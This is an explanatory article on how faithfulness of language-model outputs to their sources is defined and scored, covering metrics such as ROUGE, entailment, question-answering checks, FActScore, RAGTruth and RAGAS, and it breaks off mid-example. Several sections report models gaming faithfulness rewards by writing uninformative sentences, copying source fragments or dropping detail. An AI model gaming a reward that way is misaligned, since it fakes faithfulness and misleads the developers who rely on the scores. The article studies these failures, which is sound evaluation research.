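# Evaluating how faithfully language models represent their sources, before and after release

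## What faithfulness to a source means and how it is scored

In research on language models, faithfulness means that a model's output agrees with its source, the material it was given to represent. The source may be a news article to summarise, a contract that a user asks about, a patient's record, or web pages that a search tool has just fetched. Fetching documents and then writing from them is called retrieval-augmented generation, and AI search products commonly use it.

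Language models write fluently whether or not the source supports what they write. A summary can add a detail that is not in the article, reverse a finding, or omit the most important result, and a reader who has not opened the article is unlikely to notice. Developers therefore score faithfulness while they build a model, usually on a fixed set of documents and requests. The production rate is how often errors occur in real use after release, on documents that nobody picked for a test. Whether a model with a good test score also has a low production rate depends a good deal on what the score counted.

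### Faithful to the source, true of the world

Faithfulness to a source differs from factuality, which is agreement with the world, whatever the source says. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on detecting errors from a model's internal attention patterns, gives the example of a document that says Google was founded in 2001, when the real year is 1998. A model that answers "2001" from this document is faithful to its source but factually wrong, and answering "1998" would reverse both judgments.

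Some evaluators record both faithfulness and factuality. The labelling instructions in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) include a category for sentences that are faithful to the source but incorrect because the source is wrong, out of date or self-contradictory. Separating the two is also practical, because checking faithfulness takes only the source and the output, whereas checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) repeats this point from earlier work.

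Confusing faithfulness with factual correctness can ruin a measurement. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers by three small models to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer, and a human annotator marked the answers that contained a falsehood. Judge models, which are general language models prompted to grade another model's output, then marked the same answers. Under one prompt, they checked faithfulness to the reference and counted any claim it didn't contain against the answer. Under another, they checked factual correctness and counted only contradictions and false specifics. The annotator had found no falsehood in 147 of the answers by Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4, as judge, flagged 144 of these under the faithfulness prompt and 40 under the factual correctness prompt.

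Judges seem to have wrongly flagged correct answers mostly because those answers added true details. When the researchers removed such details from a set of answers, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 28 of the 147 under the same faithfulness prompt, so the wording alone did not determine which criterion a judge applied. These results don't count against faithfulness as a target, which Valjakka and colleagues accept is often the right one for summaries and for retrieval-augmented generation, where the source is a whole document rather than a name or a date.

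The literature usually calls both unsupported and false claims "hallucinations". Early work in language processing used the word for text unfaithful to a source. With larger models, its meaning expanded to include false statements about the world, and then conflicts with instructions or logic, as Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They would reserve the word for errors that a model states with confidence, but found that only 35% of the recent papers they audited define it that way. A "5% hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the 5% are unsupported by a source or false.

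### When a statement counts as supported

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, *Computational Linguistics*, 2023) gives the most careful definition of support. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, [statement]." For the document above, "According to the source, Google began in 2001" passes, while the same sentence with 1998 fails. The reader can judge this without knowing when Google actually began.

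The test needs a statement that makes sense by itself. Nobody can judge "It fell by a third that year" without knowing what fell and when. Annotators therefore first ask whether they can interpret the sentence in its context, then whether the source supports it. Because the test relies on an ordinary reader's judgment, it also allows inference. If a source reports that sales went from 10 million to 20 million, nearly everyone will accept that, according to the source, sales doubled. Readers will disagree about "sales boomed", and no definition of this type eliminates such borderline cases.

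Automatic methods rely on entailment, which is closely related to attribution. One text entails another when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. An output is grounded when the source supports every informative claim in it. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "grounded" this way in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* and link it to the highest degree of faithfulness, as Rashkin and colleagues define faithfulness.

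### Contradictions, additions and omissions

An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error adds something the source neither states nor implies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error. A summary saying that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic error, and readers can't tell from the article whether the addition is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues first applied the distinction at scale in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020).

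Calling an error intrinsic or extrinsic doesn't establish whether the statement is true. In the Google example, "1998" is an intrinsic error but the correct date, and an extrinsic addition may be accurate and even useful background. The terms also vary in meaning between papers. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" for a failure of the model's own knowledge, regardless of any supplied document, so "extrinsic" may refer to different errors in two papers.

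A checker can find contradictions and additions by going through the output piece by piece, but this method misses omissions, where the output leaves out something important in the source. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, according to its annual report, and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The source fully supports this reply, but the user learns nothing from it. To score omissions, an evaluator has to start from the source, list what matters in it, and look for each item in the output. Deciding what matters takes judgement, and the answer depends on the reader.

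Faithful output is also weak evidence that the model understood the source. A program that copies the opening paragraph of a report would score perfectly on attribution, and a summary may include only easy statements and skip the passage the model would have misread. Evaluators therefore test comprehension separately by asking questions about the source whose answers they already know, and they disregard how well the model writes. Conversely, a model may answer every question about a document correctly and still put an unsupported date into a 500-word account of it.

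### From labels to a score

To score a set of outputs as a percentage, an evaluator chooses a unit, labels each unit, and adds up the labels. The unit may be the whole response, the sentence, or the claim, meaning a single assertion that the source may or may not support. "The company, which employs 400 people in Leeds, lost money in 2023" is one sentence with at least three claims (the headcount, the location and the loss). If only the headcount lacks support, an evaluator scoring by sentence counts the whole sentence as unsupported, while one scoring by claim counts only a third of it as unsupported.

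Some units, such as an offer of further help, assert nothing. Jacovi and colleagues do not require support for them. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* counts sentences without substance as faithful, so padding can raise a sentence-level average.

If a summary makes 20 claims and the source supports 19 of them, its claim-level score, the share of claims that are supported, is 95%. The same summary counts as a failure in the response-level score, which is the share of outputs in which the source supports every claim.

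Length makes the difference larger. Suppose that the source supports each claim a model writes with probability *p*, independently of the others. A response of *n* claims then passes with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.99:

| Claims in the response | Expected claim-level score | Chance that the whole response passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 0.99^5, about 95% |
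| 20 | 99% | 0.99^20, about 82% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.99^50, about 61% |

Response-level scores, which pass a response only if every claim in it is supported, penalise length. If 97% of a model's claims are supported and it stops after five, it passes about 86% of the time. A model with a third of that error rate (99% supported) that writes twenty claims passes only about 82% of the time. For its 20-claim responses to pass as often as its 5-claim responses would (about 95%), the second model would need support for about 99.75% of its claims.

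*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) scored the same answers both by token (a word or piece of a word) and by whole answer. In Danish, its detector marked 17% of the tokens written by the small model Qwen3-0.6B as unsupported, and found at least one such token in 52% of its answers. The figures for the larger Qwen3-14B were 8% and 12%. The small model's rate was therefore about twice the large model's when counted by token, but more than four times as high when counted by answer.

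Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the calculation, but real errors may cluster. Suppose 100 responses make 20 claims each, and 20 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. If the errors fall at random, about 18 responses contain at least one. If they come in clusters of four, each within a single response, only five do. The claim-level score is 99% in both cases. The chance of an error may also change as a response goes on. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists reasons why a smaller share of claims might be accurate in longer answers: early mistakes lead to later ones, the model has more of its own text to keep track of, or it runs out of facts it knows well and moves on to ones it knows less well. The evidence is mixed. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites several studies in which errors become more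 common towards the end of a response, but found no systematic rise in its own data. Both papers concern factuality, and the third reason in particular should matter less when the model is given a document that contains all the facts.

So a response-level comparison between two models means little unless we also know how many claims each one writes. The strict rule is still useful for someone who will act on a whole summary and wants to know whether anything in it is wrong, because one wrong dosage among nineteen harmless statements lowers a claim-level average only slightly.

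### Who does the labelling

Human labels are the usual standard, but annotators do not fully agree. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators labelled the same 300 short answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human labelling is also slow, so most large evaluations use a model instead.

One option is a detector, a model trained specifically to label text as supported or unsupported by a source. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) describe a simple one, in which a small entailment model estimates the probability that the source entails the output. The detector flags the output when that probability falls below a threshold, which they tuned on separate examples. On summaries, its area under the ROC curve was 0.567, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, partly because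 it read only the first 800 characters of documents with a median length of 3,458. They then split each document into chunks, compared every summary sentence with every chunk, kept the best match for each sentence and averaged over the sentences, which raised the score to 0.683. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average gave 0.633. Designing a detector therefore also involves choosing between claim-level and response-level scoring.

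Judge models can read longer sources and follow written criteria, but they also pass bad outputs, so Jacovi and colleagues checked theirs against human labels. The main figure to check is the false acceptance rate, the share of ungrounded outputs that a detector or judge model wrongly passes. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 responses are grounded, and the judge passes all 80 plus half of the other 20. The reported score is 90%. A worse model with 60 grounded responses gets 80% from the same judge, so the error raises both scores and halves the gap between them from 20 points to 10.

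### Where scores enter development

Developers compare checkpoints, the saved versions of a model at successive points in training, and a faithfulness score can reveal damage that other scores, such as accuracy, miss. *GRACE* (2026) reports on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had to reason from a supplied text. Training that rewarded only correct answers improved the model's answers, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6 when scored by one judge model and from 68.2 to 64.8 when scored by another.

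The score can also be used as a reward in training, which pushes the model towards whatever the labeller marks as faithful. *GRACE* reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness from adding such a reward for each reasoning step. But the model may learn easy ways to earn the reward that don't improve its reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), where a detector rewarded each faithful sentence of a model's reasoning, the model began to produce sentences that were correct but added no information. The researchers had to add a penalty for sentences that closely repeat earlier ones. A detector used as a reward is also a poor choice for the final evaluation, because the model has already been trained with a reward that misses the same errors.

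Before release, a developer can compare a model's scores with a minimum standard. OpenAI describes testing a model without its surrounding safeguards to make sure that the model's own behaviour meets the company's "safety bar", though that example concerns forbidden content, not faithfulness. Developers then report some scores in a system card, a document describing their tests of a new model. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one major error, on prompts meant to represent real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model with web access graded the responses, so the figures measure factuality.

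The choice of prompts matters as much as the unit. In the same card, OpenAI warns that error rates on another set of tests for forbidden content do not represent average production traffic, because it built the set from cases that its existing models handled badly. Such a difficult set helps distinguish two models but is a poor guide to how often users will encounter the error.

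## The 2020 study of news summaries and the first automatic metrics

Until about 2020, researchers mostly judged a machine-written summary by how many words it shared with a summary written by a person, called the reference. The usual score was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and in its recall form it is a simple fraction:

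ROUGE-n recall = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the machine's summary) ÷ (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Papers often report an F1 version, which also lowers the score when a summary contains words that the reference doesn't.

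*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives an example of how loosely ROUGE tracks meaning. The reference is "I am writing my paper in Vancouver", and the summary adds "not" after "am". The summary keeps all seven words of the reference, so ROUGE-1 recall is 100%. It loses only one of the six word pairs, "am writing", so ROUGE-2 recall is 83%. A summary reading "The author is drafting an article in Canada" would be correct, but it shares only the word "in" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 14% and its ROUGE-2 recall is 0%.

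The calculation doesn't use the source. If the reference contains a detail that the source lacks, a model scores higher by adding it too.

### Error rates on XSum

Maynez and colleagues measured how often that happens. They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. The opening sentence of each article is the reference summary, and the rest is the source. A model has to summarize the source in one sentence, and it can't do so by copying, because the sentence that best sums up the article has been removed.

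The 2020 study used 500 test articles and five summaries of each: the BBC's own sentence and the outputs of four systems. PTGen was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article. TConvS2S was a convolutional network, and TranS2S was a transformer trained only on XSum. BertS2S was also a transformer, but it started from BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of general text. Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article, highlighted every span that the article did not support, and labelled the span intrinsic if it misrepresented the article or extrinsic if it added to the article. They were told to ignore all other aspects of the summary's quality. A summary counted as containing an error only if all three annotators had highlighted at least one word in common.

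| Summaries by | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' summaries were no more faithful to the articles than the models' were. Each was the article's opening sentence, which wasn't written to summarize the text below it. That sentence often gives a first name, a job title or a place that the article doesn't repeat, so once it is removed, nothing in the remaining text supports those details. The models had learned from 204,045 pairs of such sentences and articles, and in most of them the reference summary presumably contained something the source did not.

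However, the journalists' additions were probably true, while most of the background that the models had learned to add was not. In a second round, annotators checked the unfaithful machine summaries using Wikipedia and Google. Only 7.8% of BertS2S's summaries were unfaithful but true, and the other three systems ranged from 2.6% to 5.4%.

The percentages also depend on how one combines the annotators' judgments. About 23% of the 2,500 summaries counted as faithful under the unanimity rule. When a later project relabelled the same data by majority vote, the share fell to 10%.

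These figures are a poor guide to how often a summariser errs on other material, because error rates depend partly on the dataset. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) collected judgements on BertSum, another summariser built on BERT, with two different training datasets. After training on CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose reference summaries stay close to the text, 95% of the annotators' votes were "faithful". After training on XSum, the figure was 61%. The study had already excluded sentences copied whole from the source, so the gap isn't due only to verbatim copying.

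The finding about metrics carried over better. Maynez and colleagues computed rank correlations between automatic scores and the human faithfulness labels, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical ordering. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the three ROUGE variants and 0.19 for BERTScore, which gives credit for synonyms because it compares words by their vector representations. It was 0.43 for the probability that the article entails the summary.

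ROUGE is still in use, though Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, describe it as useful for lexical similarity but not as a direct test of faithfulness. Faujdar and Kadvani tried using ROUGE-L between source and output to detect errors. On short answers, it achieved an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.817, but only when they treated higher overlap as a sign of error. The wrong answers, which ChatGPT had written to be plausible, shared more words with the source than the right answers did. On summaries, the AUC was 0.563, close to guessing.

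### Scoring by entailment

Entailment scoring treats faithfulness as a question of entailment, which language researchers had already worked on for years. The source is the premise, and the summary, or one sentence of it, is the hypothesis. An entailment model, trained on pairs of texts that people labelled, estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the probability of entailment, and text that scores above a threshold, such as 0.5, is judged faithful.

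The direction of entailment matters because a source can entail its summary, but a summary leaves things out and so almost never entails its source. Contradictions and additions both lower the score, so you can't tell them apart from the score alone.

Entailment scoring needs no reference summary, so a developer can use it to score outputs on any document or to choose between outputs. For each article, Maynez and colleagues picked whichever of the four machine summaries had the highest entailment probability. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for BertS2S alone to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They also pointed out that a model could easily game the measure by copying a document's first sentence, which the document always entails.

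Another weakness of early entailment models was that they relied on words shared by the article and its summary. Durmus and colleagues cite an article in which inspectors say that staff at a Wrexham hospital were under "considerable pressure" while ambulances waited outside. In the summary, the inspectors rate a ward "inadequate" and find patients at risk. Their entailment model gave this summary a score of 73%. Across their data, the model's scores had essentially no correlation with human judgement.

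These models also handled long sources poorly because they had mostly learned from pairs of sentences. SummaC, a 2021 method, introduced the piece-by-piece matching that Faujdar and Kadvani later adapted to run on a laptop. Today's trained detectors, including the one behind Vectara's leaderboard, still compare an output with its source. Some, such as the detector Thoresen and Smart used, mark individual tokens.

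### Scoring by questions and answers

The other family of metrics starts from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. Wang and colleagues' version, QAGS, works as follows:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as candidate answers.
2. A language model writes questions to which these are the answers. QAGS generates up to 100, throws out duplicates and questions that its answering model can't answer, and keeps the 20 most probable.
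3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The program compares the two answers by the words they share and averages over all the questions.

One of their examples is a rugby report. In the source, Joel Moon scored his first try of the season and Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin for the first time in his career. In the summary, Kevin Sinfield scored the try and Hall was sent "to Leeds Rhino". The question of who scored their first try of the season gets the answer "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the source, so it scores 0. The question of who was sent to Leeds Rhino gets "Ryan Hall" from the summary and no answer from the source, so it also scores 0. A question about the number of matches gets "six matches" from both and scores 1. The average is 0.33, and readers can see why by reading the questions, whereas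 an entailment probability comes with no such explanation.

Durmus and colleagues' metric, FEQA, is nearly the same but skips one of the two answering steps. It hides a phrase in the summary, generates a question that the phrase should answer, and checks whether the answer found in the source matches the phrase.

On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On XSum, its correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the best word-overlap score, even though Wang and colleagues had restored each article's missing opening sentence before anyone judged the summaries.

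A question-answering metric is a chain of models, and each of them can fail. Maynez and colleagues built one too, and its correlation with faithfulness was 0.04. One of the four summarisers had written that a South Yorkshire coal mine had collapsed because of "the loss of a coal mine". The metric generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was "coal" for both the summary and the source, so it missed the error. When Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions by hand, about 94 were well formed, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78. Comparing answers by shared words also lowers the score when one text has "Donald Trump" and the other has "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

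In two papers from the same month, both using XSum, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment worked and question answering didn't, and Durmus and colleagues found the reverse. The two teams used different entailment models, question generators and samples of summaries. Their results probably reflect the particular implementations they tested and don't settle which idea was better.

Prompted language models have since replaced the specialised components. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) has a model write yes/no questions from the summary, then answer them once from the summary and once from the source, with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". The consistency score is the share of questions with matching answers. A separate hallucination score counts the questions answered "Yes" or "No" from the summary but "Unknown" from the source, which distinguishes additions from contradictions.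 Short summaries are still hard to evaluate because they don't contain enough material for many questions.

Reversing the procedure gives a test for omissions. *LongSumEval* (2026), a method for long documents, generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, with an instruction not to infer anything the summary doesn't state. Each question marked "unanswerable" is about something the summary left out. Whether these omissions are flaws depends on how well the questions pick out what matters in the source.

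### The TRUE comparison

By 2022 there were a dozen metrics, most tested only on data their developers had chosen. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 metrics on 11 existing datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrase. It converted every human annotation into a yes-or-no label for whether the whole text was consistent with its source. It reported the AUC, the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Earlier papers had mostly reported correlations across systems, from which a developer can't tell whether a metric can catch a particular bad output.

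Entailment and question-answering metrics both did well. Averaged over nine datasets, excluding two because one metric had trained on data from them, a large entailment model scored 81.5, SummaC 81.4 and Q², a question-answering metric, 80.7. BERTScore scored 71.4 and plain word overlap 63.8. On the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled, entailment scored 77.9, Q² 68.7 and word overlap 46.2, which is slightly worse than chance. Averaging the three best metrics gave 86.0 overall, because they tended to fail on different examples.

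Model size explains some of this. The entailment model had 11 billion parameters, and a smaller version scored 76.8. Q² also used 11-billion-parameter models throughout. The components used in 2020 were far weaker, which fits that year's contradictory results.

Honovich and colleagues also examined 80 examples that all three of the best metrics got wrong. They thought the human label was wrong in 35 of these, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. Some of the remaining failures were subtle. In one, the article reports that police questioned the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the generated text says she was accused of working illegally. Most of the questions still had matching answers, so the average score stayed high. All three metrics were also less accurate when the source was longer than about 200 words, which is short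 compared with the documents people now give to language models.

An AUC also does not give the false acceptance rate. That rate depends on where the developer sets the threshold, so a metric that ranks outputs well can still pass many bad ones.

### Training on the score

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, took the entailment model from TRUE and used it as a reward. They started with an 11-billion-parameter summariser that had learned from XSum in the ordinary way. It wrote a summary, the entailment model scored the summary against the article, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring outputs more likely. To stop the model from drifting into text that merely pleased the scorer, they added a second term:

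reward = (1 − α) × log P(source entails summary) + α × log(P_original ÷ P_new)

P_original and P_new are the probabilities that the model assigns, before and after training, to the words it has written. The second term falls as the new model moves away from the old one, so a larger α keeps the two closer together. Roit and colleagues tried two settings, which differed in α and in how randomly the model sampled its words. Human raters then answered yes/no questions about summaries of 100 articles.

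| | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, by the reward's own model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Attributable to the article, by human raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers the important points, by human raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

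Human raters, who had no part in the training, accepted twice as many summaries as before, so the gain in faithfulness is real. Filtering the unfaithful examples out of the training data, a much simpler remedy, had raised the acceptance rate to only 31.3%. But although the trained model scored 94.7% on the entailment measure used as its reward, people still rejected more than four in ten of its summaries. A developer who looked only at the reward would have greatly overestimated the model's faithfulness. Many of the remaining errors were names, numbers and job titles that the article didn't contain. One summary called a man an ambassador, a title the article never mentioned. The entailment model failed to detect most of these additions.

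The summaries also became 18% shorter, from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. If errors were spread evenly across tokens at the original rate, this shortening alone would raise the human figure from 27% to roughly 35%. That leaves most of the improvement unexplained, although the tokens removed were probably more error-prone than average. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary's entailment verdict changed during training (with α = 0.2). In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence in a report of two arrests. In 13, it had become vaguer, writing that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida".

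Losing some detail may not matter in a one-sentence news summary, and the raters preferred the shorter versions. But in a summary of a contract or a patient's record, the reader could need the detail that was dropped. The smallest model tested, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to about half the length of the references.

Copying was a smaller problem than Maynez and colleagues' warning might suggest. The trained model used more of the article's words, but the average length of the passages it copied rose only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.98 on a measure roughly equal to words per copied run. This may be partly because XSum's articles lack the sentence most worth copying.

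Copying became a problem for Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. Their method, CANOE, does not use an entailment model. They took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them, which gave 10,000 training questions with known short answers. Some passages deliberately misstate the fact, so a model can answer correctly only by relying on the passage. When they rewarded only correct short answers, the model began to paste fragments of the source instead of writing full answers. GPT-4o scored its writing quality on longer tasks at 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the model before this training.

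They fixed this by having the model write a long answer as well as a short one. To score the long answer, they replaced the source with it and asked the question again. If the model could still reach the correct short answer, the long answer earned the reward. With this addition, the quality score rose to 79.7. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of XSum summaries in which a detector found no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4%.

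Si and colleagues report that the trained model outperforms GPT-4o. It does so on average over 11 tasks, but not on any of the three that involve writing at length. GPT-4o scored 80.7% on XSum. The trained model's higher average comes largely from short questions about passages containing false facts, which are similar to its training tasks.

Developers still use rewards for faithfulness because training on correct answers alone can be worse. In medical question answering, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that such training improved the answers but weakened their support in the evidence, the same pattern *GRACE* found in general reasoning. A composite of five quality scores still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so a developer watching only the composite would have missed the weaker support. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised the score for factual support from 2.82 to 4.55, with little effect on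 correctness.

Copying also remains a problem. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies long answers written from retrieved documents and finds that models still learn to earn a faithfulness reward by copying, and that the common defences only move the problem elsewhere. Earlier research on AI search engines, which the paper cites, found that answers with more precise citations also contained more text copied from their sources, and that people found them less useful.

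## RAGTruth: checking answers built on retrieved documents claim by claim

Answers written from retrieved documents are usually longer than a one-sentence news summary. They draw on several passages and often mix supported statements with unsupported ones, so a developer learns little from a single verdict on the whole answer. In 2024, Cheng Niu and colleagues published RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people had marked the exact words that the source contradicted or did not support.

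RAGTruth contains 15,090 responses for training detectors and 2,700 for testing them, according to *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on one such detector. The responses came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and the models made the errors themselves rather than researchers planting them. Each model answered questions using retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and wrote prose descriptions of businesses from structured records with fields such as opening hours, a task called data-to-text.

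Annotators gave each marked span one of four labels, based on whether it conflicted with the source (an intrinsic error) or had no basis in it (an extrinsic error), and whether the problem was evident or subtle. A wrong closing time is an evident conflict, while a subtle conflict might be a change of wording that shifts the meaning. Annotators agreed on whether a response contained any error about 92% of the time, but their agreement on which words to mark was about 79%.

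The share of responses with at least one marked span varied enormously:

| Task | All six models | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 29% | 4% | 52% |
| Summarisation | 30% | 8% | 46% |
| Data-to-text | 69% | 28% | 86% |

These models are long out of date, so their error rates are now only of historical interest, but the gap between tasks is still instructive. GPT-4 was about seven times as likely to make an error when describing a business as when answering a question, perhaps partly because descriptions contain more claims and so have more chances to fail a response-level test.

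Researchers still use RAGTruth to test detectors. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does so but scores only whole answers, so a detector gets credit for flagging an answer that contains an error even if it objected to the wrong sentence. *LUMINA* adds responses from the newer Llama3-8B. A detector that finds the frequent errors of 2023 models may do worse on current models, whose errors are probably rarer and harder to spot.

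### Supported claims divided by all claims

To get a claim-level score, an evaluator splits a response into claims, finds the evidence for each claim, labels the claim as supported or not, and divides the number of supported claims by the total.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to biographies. Three systems wrote about 183 people, and human annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. The paper checks claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Checking one biography cost about $4.

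| System | Requests answered | Claims per biography | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| Perplexity AI, with web search | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

FActScore mainly measures factuality, with Wikipedia as the authority. InstructGPT and ChatGPT generated their text without a source document. To measure faithfulness instead, an evaluator replaces Wikipedia with the source the model received.

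Annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant to the person, and irrelevant claims lowered a system's score. Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the request. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would be roughly 85%, so they account for more than half of its shortfall. Some of those claims may have been faithful to the pages Perplexity had fetched.

Annotators and automatic checkers can also mislabel a claim when they miss the evidence for it. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, and decided that three of the labels were wrong. One claim said that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. Arbore's Wikipedia page doesn't mention this, but the page about *Românul* does. An automatic checker that retrieves only a few passages can make the same mistake, and its score will then count the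 claim against the writer even though a source supports it.

The automatic version of FActScore gives a judge model one claim at a time, with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, which is the difference between the estimated and human scores for a whole system. No single estimator achieved this for all three systems tested. One that combined a small Llama model with a second, probability-based check came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but its score for Perplexity was 9.9 points too low. With ChatGPT as the judge, the estimate was only 0.8 points off for Perplexity, but 5.1 points too high for InstructGPT and 6.8 points too high for ChatGPT.

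ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims, but most of its mistakes were wrongly accepted claims, which raised the score. The Llama estimator's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. A checker can therefore produce an accurate average and still be too unreliable to flag particular sentences. Min and colleagues recommend running both estimators, because a developer with a new model doesn't know in advance which will be closer. Both ranked the three systems correctly.

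The score also doesn't account for what a response leaves out. In one example, a biography of Mary I of England has high factual precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can raise its score by writing less or declining difficult requests. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of requests declined and the average number of claims alongside the score. In their later automatic evaluation, GPT-4 wrote about 61 claims per biography and the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca about 17.

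### The RAGAS metric

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced an evaluation package that computes the same ratio for retrieval-augmented generation. Its "Faithfulness" metric uses two prompts. The first has a judge model turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The second supplies the retrieved text and has the judge briefly explain whether the text supports each statement, then answer yes or no. If the judge answers yes for eight of ten statements, the score is 0.8. The judge receives everything the system retrieved, so it doesn't search separately for evidence.

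Es and colleagues tested the metric on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and annotators chose the more faithful answer. The metric's choice matched theirs 95% of the time. When ChatGPT instead rated each answer from 0 to 10, the match was 72%, so splitting the answer into statements helped.

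But this comparison was easy because the events were more recent than ChatGPT's training data, so ChatGPT mostly had to guess without the page. The 95% figure is evidence that the metric can distinguish a grounded answer from a guess. It doesn't establish that a score of 0.9 means 90% of the statements are supported, or that the metric can separate two good systems.

Different packages also calculate "faithfulness" differently. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used the metric from another package, DeepEval, which penalises only claims that contradict the retrieved text. Answers written with retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902. When the model was given no documents, the score rose to 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict. Those answers should have scored close to zero under the RAGAS definition, since an empty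 text cannot support any statement.

### When splitting a sentence changes the verdict

Claim-by-claim scoring assumes that each claim means the same by itself as it did in the sentence. Suppose a source states: "The council will close Mill Road library in June unless it raises £40,000." A model answers: "Mill Road library will close in June unless the council raises £40,000." The answer is plainly faithful. A careless splitter might turn it into three claims:

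1. There is a library called Mill Road library.
2. Mill Road library will close in June.
3. To keep the library open, the council must raise £40,000.

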